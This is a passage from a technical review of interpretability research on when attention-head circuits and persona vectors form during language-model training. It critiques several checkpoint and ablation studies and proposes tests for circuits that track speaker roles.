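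A crosscoder's dictionary also leaves out part of the difference between the models. Using all its features, Minder and colleagues closed 78% of the gap near the start of the reply but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's states that the crosscoder didn't rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did. The team studied one layer of a small model in most detail, though they saw similar artefacts in Llama 3 models. Their features are directions in the residual stream, and the results don't identify the heads that write them.

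### Heads that enter reasoning circuits

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked directly for new attention heads. Their subject is mathematics, so the results can show that post-training brings heads into a circuit, but not that it does so for conversation.

They scored each connection between components with a more careful version of the gradient approximation. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

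$$s_{uv}=(z_u-z_u')\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\bigg|_{z'+\frac km(z-z')}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the states for two contrasting prompts and $L$ measures the change in the output. Averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between the states handles the curve of the softmax better. In the "Ana Silva" example, where a single gradient gave −0.25 for a real change of −0.73, averaging the gradients at attention scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives −0.67.

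The researchers kept the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. They call a head emergent if it is in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the original model's. The pattern differed by training method:

- Distillation, here training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, added many heads, mostly in early and middle layers. About two-thirds of the original circuit's heads stayed active.
- Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added heads in middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. About half of them appeared in the first 100 steps, and most lasted to the end.
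- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, brought in heads and dropped them again as the reward rose and fell. It left a small final set that had little in common with the heads from fine-tuning.

The differences between post-training methods also matter for conversation, because an attention head that joins a circuit during supervised fine-tuning could leave it in a later stage.

If the emergent heads are necessary for the new ability, removing them should lower the model's scores. The researchers set five to ten heads to zero in two distilled models and tested the models on problems from school mathematics competitions. The table shows the percentage solved.

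| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| In the original model's circuit only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The results don't support a clear role for the emergent heads. AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem. On AMC, the smaller model's score fell more when the researchers removed heads that had supposedly left the circuit than when they removed the emergent heads. The larger model did better on three of the four benchmarks without its emergent heads. Removing about ten heads that came from supervised fine-tuning did more damage, often bringing scores close to zero, but removing the trivia heads had the same effect on the smaller distilled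 model. Such a collapse may mean only that the model needs those heads to produce sensible text.

A head can also count as "emergent" without being new. The circuit contains only the highest-scoring connections, so a head that was just below the cutoff before training and just above it afterwards would count, although Pandere and colleagues would call a small change in strength gating. The two models also received different text. The original model's main prompt contained its own style of answer ("To determine the molecular ..."), and its contrasting prompt contained the reasoning model's style ("Okay, so I have this problem ..."). The researchers reversed the two prompts for the reasoning model, so some heads may have entered the circuit because the text was different.

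Another of the team's experiments suggests that some of these heads already had a function before GRPO. The team took heads that emerged during the first 100 steps of GRPO and halved their output in the model from before that training. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its scores on two other tests rose. The samples are small, but heads that formed only during training should have had no effect at that point, so GRPO may have put existing heads to new use rather than created new ones.

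### A direction that steers only some base models

A third possibility is that the base model already represents something but doesn't use it until post-training connects it to the output. Shengjie Xu's *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) studied this with analogies in seven base models and their tuned versions. Xu averaged the residual stream over prompts for an explanation by analogy, subtracted the average over prompts for a literal explanation, and added the difference to the model's states while it answered literal prompts.

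A language model judged the quality of the analogy ($q$), the fluency ($f$) and whether the answer addressed the question ($i$), each from 1 to 5. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{3}{1/q+1/f+1/i}$$

| Model | Steered base model | Steered tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
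| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 |

Xu could extract the direction from every base model, but the Gemma base models hardly responded to it. According to Xu, their pretraining contained no instruction data. The Qwen base models, which had seen such data in pretraining, responded almost as strongly as their tuned versions. Xu concludes that exposure to instructions, at any stage of training, determines whether the direction can affect behaviour. If the same were true of speaker roles, a base model might represent who is speaking without acting on it, and tuning would connect that representation to behaviour.

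The scoring makes the contrast hard to interpret. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for addressing the question in every condition. With $i=1.2$ and full marks for everything else, $H$ is only 2.43, so no direction could have raised these models to the level of their tuned versions. Xu accepts that the Gemma results can't fully separate an inactive direction from a general failure to follow instructions, and relies on the Qwen models instead. But the table shows final scores, not the gain from steering. Tuned models scored between 2.97 and 3.22 without steering, so the Qwen-2.5-14B base model's 3.05 could mean that it responds to the direction or that it answers questions reasonably well anyway.

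The link to instruction data is also uncertain. Xu lists Llama-3.1's pretraining as pure next-token prediction, like Gemma's, yet Llama's base model falls between those of the other two families. The families also differ in architecture and data, and the study covers only one style of explanation.

### What unreadable chat tokens show

The simplest argument that post-training builds new parts is that some base models can't handle the chat format. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got gibberish. They infer that the format is a product of post-training rather than a property of the underlying weights.

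This conclusion is reasonable for the special tokens. If a token hardly ever occurs in pretraining, its vector stays close to its random starting value, so every chat-formatted prompt contains several vectors the model has not learned to use. But the conclusion may not hold for the roles, because "user" and "assistant" are ordinary words. A model could fail to interpret the special tokens and still keep track of who is speaking in an interview.

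Tuned models that have learned to respond to requests can also fail when the format is unfamiliar. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model that follows instructions in the template it was tuned on. Its tokenizer has no special tokens for three common chat formats, and in those formats the model treats the markers as noise. Not all base models fail on chat tokens. Gupta and colleagues' Qwen-2.5 base models followed misleading cues about as often in chat format as in plain text, so they could evidently read the prompts.

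Because of the gibberish, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to compare the base model on plain prompts with the tuned model on chat prompts. On open questions such as "what fascinates you?", the word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and 34% of the tuned model's. They point out that the difference could come from the tuning or the format. They suggest testing this by giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching format, but didn't run the test.

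For roles, the version of the Ana and Ben exchange with swapped labels can do the job. Let $D$ again be the logit difference, here after "What is my name?", and $D'$ its value when the two introductions swap speakers but keep their words. The effect of the role is

$$r=\frac{D-D'}{2}$$

A researcher would first measure $r$ in the base model on a plain transcript, after a few example exchanges that show the format but never require the model to know who said what. They would then put the same conversation in the chat template and train only the vectors of the special tokens, with every other weight fixed. This gives the tokens a meaning without changing any attention head. The right reply in the training conversations should not depend on the speaker's role, because otherwise training could produce vectors that prompt the model to distinguish the roles.

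| $r$ in the base model's transcript | $r$ in the template, with only the token vectors trained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The tokens were new and the roles were not |
| Large | Near zero | The base model tracks speakers, but tuning must build the link to the template |
| Near zero | Near zero | Tuning builds the tracking of roles |

The last explanation also requires that the tuned model have a large $r$ on the same transcript and that the base model be able to copy a name correctly when the question doesn't depend on the speaker.

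## Measuring when a circuit appears during training

If a base model can use the labels in a transcript to work out who "my" refers to, that ability formed during pretraining. To find out when, a researcher has to run the same tests on a series of checkpoints. No published study seems to have done this for speaker roles or addressees, but researchers have dated simpler circuits for copying names, choosing verb forms and continuing repeated sequences. Their work shows that such dates can easily mislead.

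### Setting up the measurement

Checkpoints should be close together early in training and further apart later, because simple circuits tend to form in the first few per cent of training. If eleven checkpoints are spread evenly over a trillion tokens, the second comes only at 100 billion. If each checkpoint instead comes at twice the token count of the one before, eleven cover the range from 1 billion to 1,024 billion, and the researcher can date any change in that range to within a factor of two. The researcher can then add more checkpoints inside the interval where the change happened.

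Publicly released checkpoints limit how precisely we can date a circuit's appearance. For most of Pythia's training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. To get more detail in *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) also used a separately trained Pythia model with a checkpoint every 50 steps in the period that interested them. Post-training needs its own closely spaced checkpoints, since 50 steps of fine-tuning were enough to change behaviour in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

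The prompt format has to stay the same at every checkpoint, so Ana and Ben's exchange remains a plain transcript even for the finished chat model. Early checkpoints may also need higher numerical precision. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu had to run Pythia 1B with 32-bit numbers because some attention values at the earliest checkpoints were too small for the 16-bit format.

At each checkpoint, the researcher scores the behaviour, the candidate head's attention pattern and the effect of intervening on that head. Scoring the plain name-copying task as well helps check that the model can already retrieve a name.

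The researcher should choose the rule for onset before looking at the curves. If $s(t_i)$ is a score at checkpoint $t_i$, a simple rule is

$$t_{\text{on}}=\min\{\,t_i : s(t_i)\ge\tau \ \text{and}\ s(t_{i+1})\ge\tau\,\}$$

The second condition prevents a single noisy checkpoint from counting as the onset. The threshold $\tau$ can be a fixed value or a share of the final score, such as half. Using a share lets us compare scores with different units, but it gives an onset even to a score that ends up negligible, so the rule also needs a minimum final value. The onset is an interval because the score crossed the threshold somewhere between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$.

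Finally, the researcher should repeat the procedure on models trained with different seeds, which set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Head 7 in layer 13 of one model has no special relation to head 7 in layer 13 of another, so the researcher has to search each model separately, then compare what the heads do and when they form.

### Three dates for one head

In the exchange between Ana and Ben, $r$ is half the change in the logit difference when the two introductions swap speakers. Suppose one head in the final model copies the right name. Its attention score is its attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one, averaged over both versions, so a head that ignores the speaker scores zero. Its causal effect is the fall in $r$ when the researcher replaces its output with an average. These numbers are invented:

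| Training tokens | Effect of the role, $r$ | Attention score | Fall in $r$ without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| 2 billion | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 16 billion | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 32 billion | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

If onset is defined as reaching half of the final value, the attention pattern appears at 2 billion tokens, the behaviour at 8 billion and the causal effect at 16 billion. At 2 billion tokens, the head attends to the right name but has no effect on the answer, perhaps because its value and output matrices don't yet copy names. At 8 billion, the model usually answers correctly, but removing the head hardly matters, so other components must be producing most of the behaviour. The head becomes important later, when the behaviour has almost stopped improving. It would therefore be wrong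 to say that the circuit formed at 2 billion tokens, because only the attention pattern had appeared by then.

Dividing the fall by $r$ gives the share of the behaviour that depends on the head, here 65% at the end of training. This share is unreliable while $r$ is small. At 2 billion tokens, random variation of 0.05 would look like half of the behaviour. For this reason, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) leaves the earliest checkpoints out of its ranking of heads.

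### How a score can make gradual change look sudden

Yao and colleagues studied how models match a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They tested Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M trained with different seeds. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of pairs right. At step 2,000, the median for the ten 410M models was 96.9%.

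The change may have been less abrupt than these figures suggest. In the exchange between Ana and Ben, a model with bias $b$ and pronoun effect $e$ answers both questions correctly only if

$$e>|b|$$

Suppose the bias stays at 1 while the effect grows steadily from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Pair accuracy is then zero at the first three checkpoints and 100% at the fourth. It jumps when the effect exceeds the bias, even though the effect was already growing. The models in the verb study had this kind of bias, since they always preferred the singular verb at steps 256 and 512. Pair accuracy would have been close to zero at those steps whether or not the subject's number had begun to affect their predictions.

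A continuous score avoids the problem. Yao and colleagues also report one, the average difference in log probability between the right and the wrong verb. Half of their test sentences need a singular verb and half need a plural one, so a constant preference for the singular cancels out.

Answers of several tokens have a similar effect. If a name has five tokens and the model predicts each correctly with probability $p$, it produces the whole name with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the score for the full name goes from 0.03 to 0.17 and then 0.59.

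Thresholds on attention can also exaggerate a change. An attention sink is a head that directs much of its attention to the first token regardless of the text. Xu counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times a baseline for other positions. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But those checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens, are 147 billion tokens apart. Many heads could also have approached the threshold slowly and crossed it at about the same time. The average ratio at more closely spaced checkpoints would show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

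### Tracing a mature head backward

A researcher who has found an important head in the final model can trace it back through earlier checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin did this for name copying, as in "After Ana and Ben reached the shop, Ana gave a drink to".

Pythia models' accuracy in choosing between the two names starts near 50%, falls well below that early in training and then climbs to nearly 100%. In Pythia 160M, the low point is 31.7% at step 2,000. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine retrained versions of this model. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss curve didn't reveal the drop in accuracy.

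In the final version of each model, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In the 160M model this is head 9 in layer 8. It attends from the end of the sentence to the second "Ana" and lowers the score of that name. They measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. "Direct effect" in the table is what the head's output adds to the logit of the repeated name.

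| Model | Measure | Low point | Next measured checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Attention to the second mention | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
| | Direct effect | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |
| Pythia 410M | Attention to the second mention | 0.062 | 0.722 | 0.336 |
| | Direct effect | −0.01 | −0.25 | −2.10 |
| Pythia 1B | Attention to the second mention | 0.014 | Not reported | 0.527 |
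| | Direct effect | −0.03 | Not reported | −7.27 |

At the 160M model's next checkpoint, 1,000 steps later, the head's attention had reached 91% of its final value, but its direct effect had reached only 22%. In the 410M model, attention was more than twice its final value while the direct effect was at 12%. If onset were defined as reaching half of the final value, it would come earlier for the attention pattern than for the direct effect in both models.

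Backward tracing shows that this head was almost inactive at the low point. But an inactive head can't explain why the models preferred the wrong name, since without any relevant mechanism they should have scored about 50%. To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin searched again at the low point. In Pythia 160M they found 21 heads, out of 144, whose normal output made the answer worse. Tracing only the mature head would have missed them. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 0.80. When the researchers changed which name these heads read at its first mention, they supported the new name instead, so they evidently copy whatever name they read.

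The causal role of a position can also reverse. Replacing the residual stream at the second "Ana" improved the logit difference by 0.95 at the low point and reduced it by 4.12 at the end of training. A rule based only on effect size would count the harmful early effect as the start of the mature mechanism, so the rule must also specify direction.

Transplanting weights helps show what was missing at the early checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin put the mature head's query, key, value and output weights into the model from the low point and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap to the final logit difference in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Evidently, the rest of the early network could already make some use of the head. The same test would suit a head that tracks speakers. If transplanting its mature weights into an early checkpoint gives a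 large $r$, the parts that supply its input were already in place.

### Searching afresh at each checkpoint

Yao and colleagues instead rescored every head at each checkpoint for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the gap between the verbs that disappears when they replace the head's output with an average. Sufficiency is the recovered share $R$ from activation patching, using a patch from the sentence with the other subject. The table gives the lower of the two scores for each of the three main heads in Pythia 1B.

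| Training step | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.4% | 42.5% | At most 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 30.7% | 49.4% | At most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 18.0% | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 15.1% | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 14.2% | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The behaviour changed little during this turnover. Accuracy on pairs was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, and the average log-probability gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. Tracing the final model's leading head back through training would put its onset at step 18,000, although the model had been choosing the right verb since step 2,000.

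Replacement was also common in the ten smaller models. The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of them, and the set of three strongest heads changed in all ten. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three models, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. Similar turnover may explain why caving in Gupta and colleagues' models correlated with the attention of a head chosen again at each checkpoint but not with that of a fixed head.

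The neurons that supply information to these heads were more stable. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons in the MLP layers at the subject and counted how many they needed to reach 50% on both measures. In Pythia 1B, the estimate fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final set. As head 7 in layer 13 took over, many neurons that had acted through the older head began to act through it instead.

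Two of the smaller models were exceptions. Both had spikes in their training loss, after which their sets of neurons were almost entirely new. In one model, the final set shared no neurons with the set at step 50,000, and in the other it shared one. The order of events in a single training run can therefore be partly due to chance events in that run.

Speaker tracking could develop in the same uneven way. The part that reads "User:" might form early and persist, while the head that uses this information to find the right name changes several times. The two parts would then need separate dates.

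A fresh search takes much more compute than backward tracing. For a model with 1,024 heads, 20 checkpoints and five seeds, it takes about 100,000 runs per pair of prompts, though a gradient screen can reduce this number. A fresh search also tends to overrate the top-scoring head, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Both teams reduced this problem by choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

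The methods work best together because backward tracing shows when a particular head formed, and a fresh search shows whether the model was already doing the same job in another way.

### Whether cheap signals can replace ablation

Attention patterns take much less compute to measure than causal effects, so they would be a useful substitute if they gave the same dates for when a circuit forms. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether they do on checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

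Xu classified the heads of each final model by where they attend, for example as previous-token heads or as first-token heads (attention sinks). At earlier checkpoints, Xu measured two cheap signals for the same heads. One was selectivity, which is the attention to the expected position divided by a baseline for other positions. The other was the participation ratio, which measures how varied a head's outputs are. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a matrix of outputs for many inputs, then

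$$\text{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m\sigma_m^2}$$

Outputs that always lie along one direction have a PR of 1, and outputs spread equally over ten directions have a PR of 10.

Xu then set the outputs of the whole group to zero and compared the change in accuracy with the changes from doing the same to five random groups of the same size. The last column gives the difference, measured in standard deviations of the random groups. A clearly negative value means the model depended on these heads more than on others.

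| Model and training tokens | Heads | Selectivity | PR | Accuracy change against random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 0.5 billion | First-token | 1.0 | 10.5 | +0.9 |
| Pythia 1B, 1 billion | Previous-token | 74 | 32 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 2 billion | First-token | 3.1 | 12.2 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 1B, 6 billion | First-token | 8.7 | 39.7 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 1B, 2 billion | First-token | 0.6 | 11.4 | −6.1 |
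| OLMoE, 419 billion | First-token | 29.6 | 37.9 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 838 billion | First-token | 187 | 31.7 | −5.8 |

Neither signal matched the ablation results. Pythia's previous-token heads had a strong attention pattern and a high PR at 1 billion tokens, but removing them did not reduce accuracy and lowered the loss. OLMo's future first-token heads already mattered at 2 billion tokens, although they did not yet favour the first token. In OLMoE, selectivity increased sixfold between 419 and 838 billion tokens, from just below the threshold of 30 to far above it, but the effect of removal stayed about the same.

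Xu describes the OLMo result as the heads' function appearing before their attention pattern. But the test measures whether the model needs the heads for prediction in general, not whether it needs them as attention sinks, so at 2 billion tokens the heads might have served a different function that they later lost. A plausible explanation for the Pythia result is that a previous-token head helps to continue repeated sequences only once an induction head in a later layer can use its output. Xu did not test this explanation and leaves the cause open.

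The standard deviations come from only five random groups, so their exact sizes mean little. In one of Xu's tests on a final model, the loss was 36 standard deviations above the controls, largely because the five controls happened to be very similar to one another.

A third signal that takes little compute to measure is whether heads tend to focus their attention on the same inputs. Removing the groups that Xu found this way in OLMo and Pythia hurt performance. In OLMoE, however, removing a group of 22 heads lowered the loss, even though the clustering that produced the group matched known head types better than random divisions of the data did. The measured effect of removing a group also depends on the score used. Removing one group from Pythia raised the average loss by only 0.05 but reduced accuracy from 28% to 21% and the logit of the correct token by 3.0.

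In the Ana and Ben example, a head's attention to the right name would help in choosing which checkpoints and heads to test by ablation, but it wouldn't show when the circuit formed.

### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

Induction heads have the best-known onset of any circuit. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form during a short period of training when in-context learning improves sharply and the loss curve has a visible bump. They called this a phase change, and later researchers often treat it as the standard example of a sudden transition inside a model.

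In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu looked at ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test used 2,000 random token sequences in which a pair A B occurs and A later appears again. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the earlier B was at least 50 times the baseline. Induction heads and previous-token heads appeared within the first 2.1% of training in all three models.

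OLMo had its induction circuit at 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads became attention sinks only by 264 billion. OLMoE already had its circuit by its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, but half of its heads became sinks only by 419 billion. The number of sinks rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE.

Whether sinks or induction came first depends on the rule used to date them. OLMo's first sink appeared in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, earlier than Xu's date for induction. In layer 2, sinks were not visible until 264 billion tokens. It is reasonable to date sinks either from when the first one appears or from when half of all heads are sinks, but the two dates differ by a factor of 26.

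Xu compares Pythia with OLMo to study the effect of training data, and OLMo with OLMoE to study the effect of architecture. But Pythia and OLMo also differ in architectural details, and the study has only one training run of each model, so differences between seeds could account for part of the variation.

The heads in an induction circuit also change during training. Two-thirds of the final circuit's heads passed the attention test within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, but the circuit at formation and the final one had an overlap $J$ of only about a third. Both figures can hold because the early circuit may include heads that later drop out. For example, if an early circuit of five heads includes two of the final three, it contains two-thirds of the final circuit, but the overlap is $2/6$. Finding most of the final heads at an early checkpoint therefore does not show that the circuit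 was already the same.

Some of the heads that left became attention sinks and stopped mattering for induction. Others began to attend to an earlier copy of the current token. These still mattered for induction but no longer passed the attention test for it, so a search based on attention alone would have excluded them from the final circuit.

### Persona vectors in pretraining

The closest existing work on when a model's conversational features form is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). It studies persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. The paper covers four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, with eight checkpoints in the first 63 billion. It repeats the work on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B,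 a multilingual model.

Persona vectors usually come from chat models with a system prompt that asks for the trait. Base models don't reliably follow such prompts, so the researchers used text for the model to continue. A short passage describes a character called Alex as cruel or as kind, and a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside" then breaks off. Twenty situations and five pairs of descriptions give 100 continuations for each side of a trait. Another language model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep those that pass 50 on both. The persona vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the average states over the generated tokens:

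$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

To test the vector, they add it to the model's states while the model continues 20 other situations without any description of Alex's character:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the model's states at that layer. State lengths vary greatly during training, so without scaling by $\mu$, the same addition could be very large at one checkpoint and negligible at another. For most traits in Olmo, $c$ was 0.5, which makes the addition half as long as a typical state.

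Usable vectors appeared at about 0.22% of Olmo's pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect at about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end of pretraining. By 21 billion tokens, adding the evil vector could turn a continuation about business competitors into one in which Alex kills them. Random directions of the same size, and vectors made from the same continuations with shuffled labels, had effects close to zero. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

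The traits may have been represented earlier. Before this point, the continuations were incoherent or didn't express the trait, so the researchers had nothing to average. In Apertus, vectors already worked at the first public checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), so the study shows only that the traits were represented by then.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that vectors from early Olmo checkpoints still steer the finished chat model. They conclude that post-training inherits these directions rather than building them. The timing supports this, because the vectors appear almost 6 trillion tokens before Olmo's midtraining, when Ai2 added instruction data. This is good evidence that post-training draws on older representations of character, as the persona selection model predicts.

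The early directions differ from the final ones. At the first usable checkpoint, their cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. That is far higher than for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but only about 30% of the early vector's length lies along the final direction. That part alone might be enough to steer the later model. In Apertus, though, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat model.

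The comparison across post-training stages is less reliable. In Olmo, supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect of steering only for the impolite trait, and the larger reductions for evil and sycophancy came with DPO. The effect of evil vectors rose after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers think this is because vectors are easier to extract from tuned models, but that can't explain the rise here, because all the vectors came from the base model. The tuned models also received prompts in their chat format, and the researchers retuned the steering strength for them, so the training stage wasn't the only thing that changed.

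The vector extracted for a trait also depends on how the trait appears in text. At the end of pretraining, the team extracted evil vectors from short stories and from dialogues with speaker labels, in addition to descriptions. Each kind of vector had an effect on the other kinds' test prompts, but their pairwise cosine similarities were below 0.5. Dialogue was the hardest source to use, with 14% of pairs passing the filter, compared with 72% for descriptions. The onset dates come from descriptions alone, so they may not apply to a character in a conversation.

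### Why a persona direction isn't an addressing circuit

A persona vector represents what a character is like, whereas an addressing circuit must identify who wrote a message and whom it is for. In the main experiments, the model continues a third-person text about Alex, with no user, assistant or "you" that refers to the model. Even the sycophantic vector represents someone who agrees with his friends and colleagues rather than with a user.

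In the exchange between Ana and Ben, a polite model and an impolite one should both answer "Ana" when Ana asks for her name. A vector that changes only the tone of the reply would not change $r$. A model could therefore have all four persona vectors and still confuse the speakers.

Like the self-index, a persona vector is a direction, not a mechanism, and the study doesn't trace which heads or MLP layers write or read it.

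The method could still be adapted to speaker roles. At every checkpoint, a researcher could put the same neutral text after "User:" and after "Assistant:" and subtract one average state from the other, much as Li and colleagues did for the self-index in finished chat models. Because the researcher supplies the text, the model wouldn't have to write coherently, and the measurements could start before 13 billion tokens. A difference between the states would show only that the label affects them. To find when a circuit forms, the researcher would also have to identify the heads that carry this difference to the answer and measure how much $r$ falls without them at each checkpoint.

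## Evidence that a circuit is specific to conversation

If removing a head lowers $r$, the effect of the speaker's role, the model depends on that head in the conversation tested. It may also depend on the head for stories, name copying or grammar, so showing that the head is part of a conversational circuit requires further tests.

### Five claims about a head

| Claim | Test with Ana and Ben | What could still mislead |
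|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Remove the head and measure the fall in the score | The model may need the head for all text |
| Sufficient | Patch only this head from the "my" run into the "your" run | Other heads may be sufficient too |
| Readable | Train a probe to tell "my" from "your" in the head's output | The model may not use that information |
| Specific | Compare the damage in the chat with the damage in other tasks | The comparison may leave out a task that also needs the head |
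| Portable | Move the head's output into a different conversation | The output may carry names or wording along with the role |

A head can pass a test of necessity but fail a test of sufficiency. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues trained an edit on the outputs of all the heads in layer 8, which made the model act as if the two names had swapped positions. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 weakened the edit most. But editing head 6 alone never produced the expected name, and editing both heads did so less than 20% of the time. A sufficient set of heads also may not be the only one, since Nam and colleagues found several sufficient sub-circuits for one task.

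### Selectivity

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores specificity with a simple formula. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to task $f$ when head $h$ is removed, the head's selectivity for a target task is

$$s_h=\Delta_{\text{target}}(h)-\max_{f\neq\text{target}}\Delta_f(h)$$

Suppose removing a head lowers the logit difference by 3.0 points in the chat between Ana and Ben, 2.8 in the story with a guest and a host, and 0.3 in plain name copying. If name copying is the only comparison, the selectivity is 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7, and the head seems specific to conversation. Including the story reduces the selectivity to 3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2, because the head tracks speakers in general, not only chat users.

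Adding a comparison task can lower selectivity but never raise it, because the formula subtracts the largest damage to any comparison task. A high selectivity therefore depends on which tasks the researcher included. The formula also uses raw damage, so when tasks have different baseline scores, it is better to use the share of each task's score that was lost.

### A stress test on three models

Quirke tested whether heads that pass the easier tests also carry a state that works in another prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 did five kinds of short task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Factual questions served as a further comparison. The tasks come in opposed versions, such as adding hours to a time and subtracting them. None of the tasks involves a conversation, so the study is evidence about the methods,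 not about speaker roles.

Quirke collected four kinds of evidence, in order of increasing strength:

1. *Necessity.* For each model and task, Quirke ranked the heads by selectivity and took the top five. The damage is the fall in the log probability of the right answer, measured in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.
2. *Decodability.* A simple probe tried to identify the task from the heads' outputs.
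3. *Repair.* After removing a head everywhere, Quirke restored its normal output either in the prompt or in the answer, and measured how much of the damage disappeared.
4. *Cross-prompt transfer.* Quirke moved a head's output from a source prompt to a target prompt that matched it in wording and answer format but needed a different operation. If the head carries the operation, the target's answer should change to fit the source's operation.

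Patching can raise the score of the source's answer without transferring the operation, so the last test needs matched controls. In the *same-computation* control, the source and target need the same operation but differ in surface form. In the *same-answer* control, the source and target have the same answer but need different operations. Quirke also used random changes of equal size, and patched some prompts with their own outputs to check that patching itself did no harm. To pass, a patch had to change the top-ranked answer, not just shift probabilities slightly.

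Of the 18 combinations of model and task, 13 had a cleanly selective set of five heads. In two others the set did broader damage, and in three it failed the selectivity test. Probes identified the task from the five heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy.

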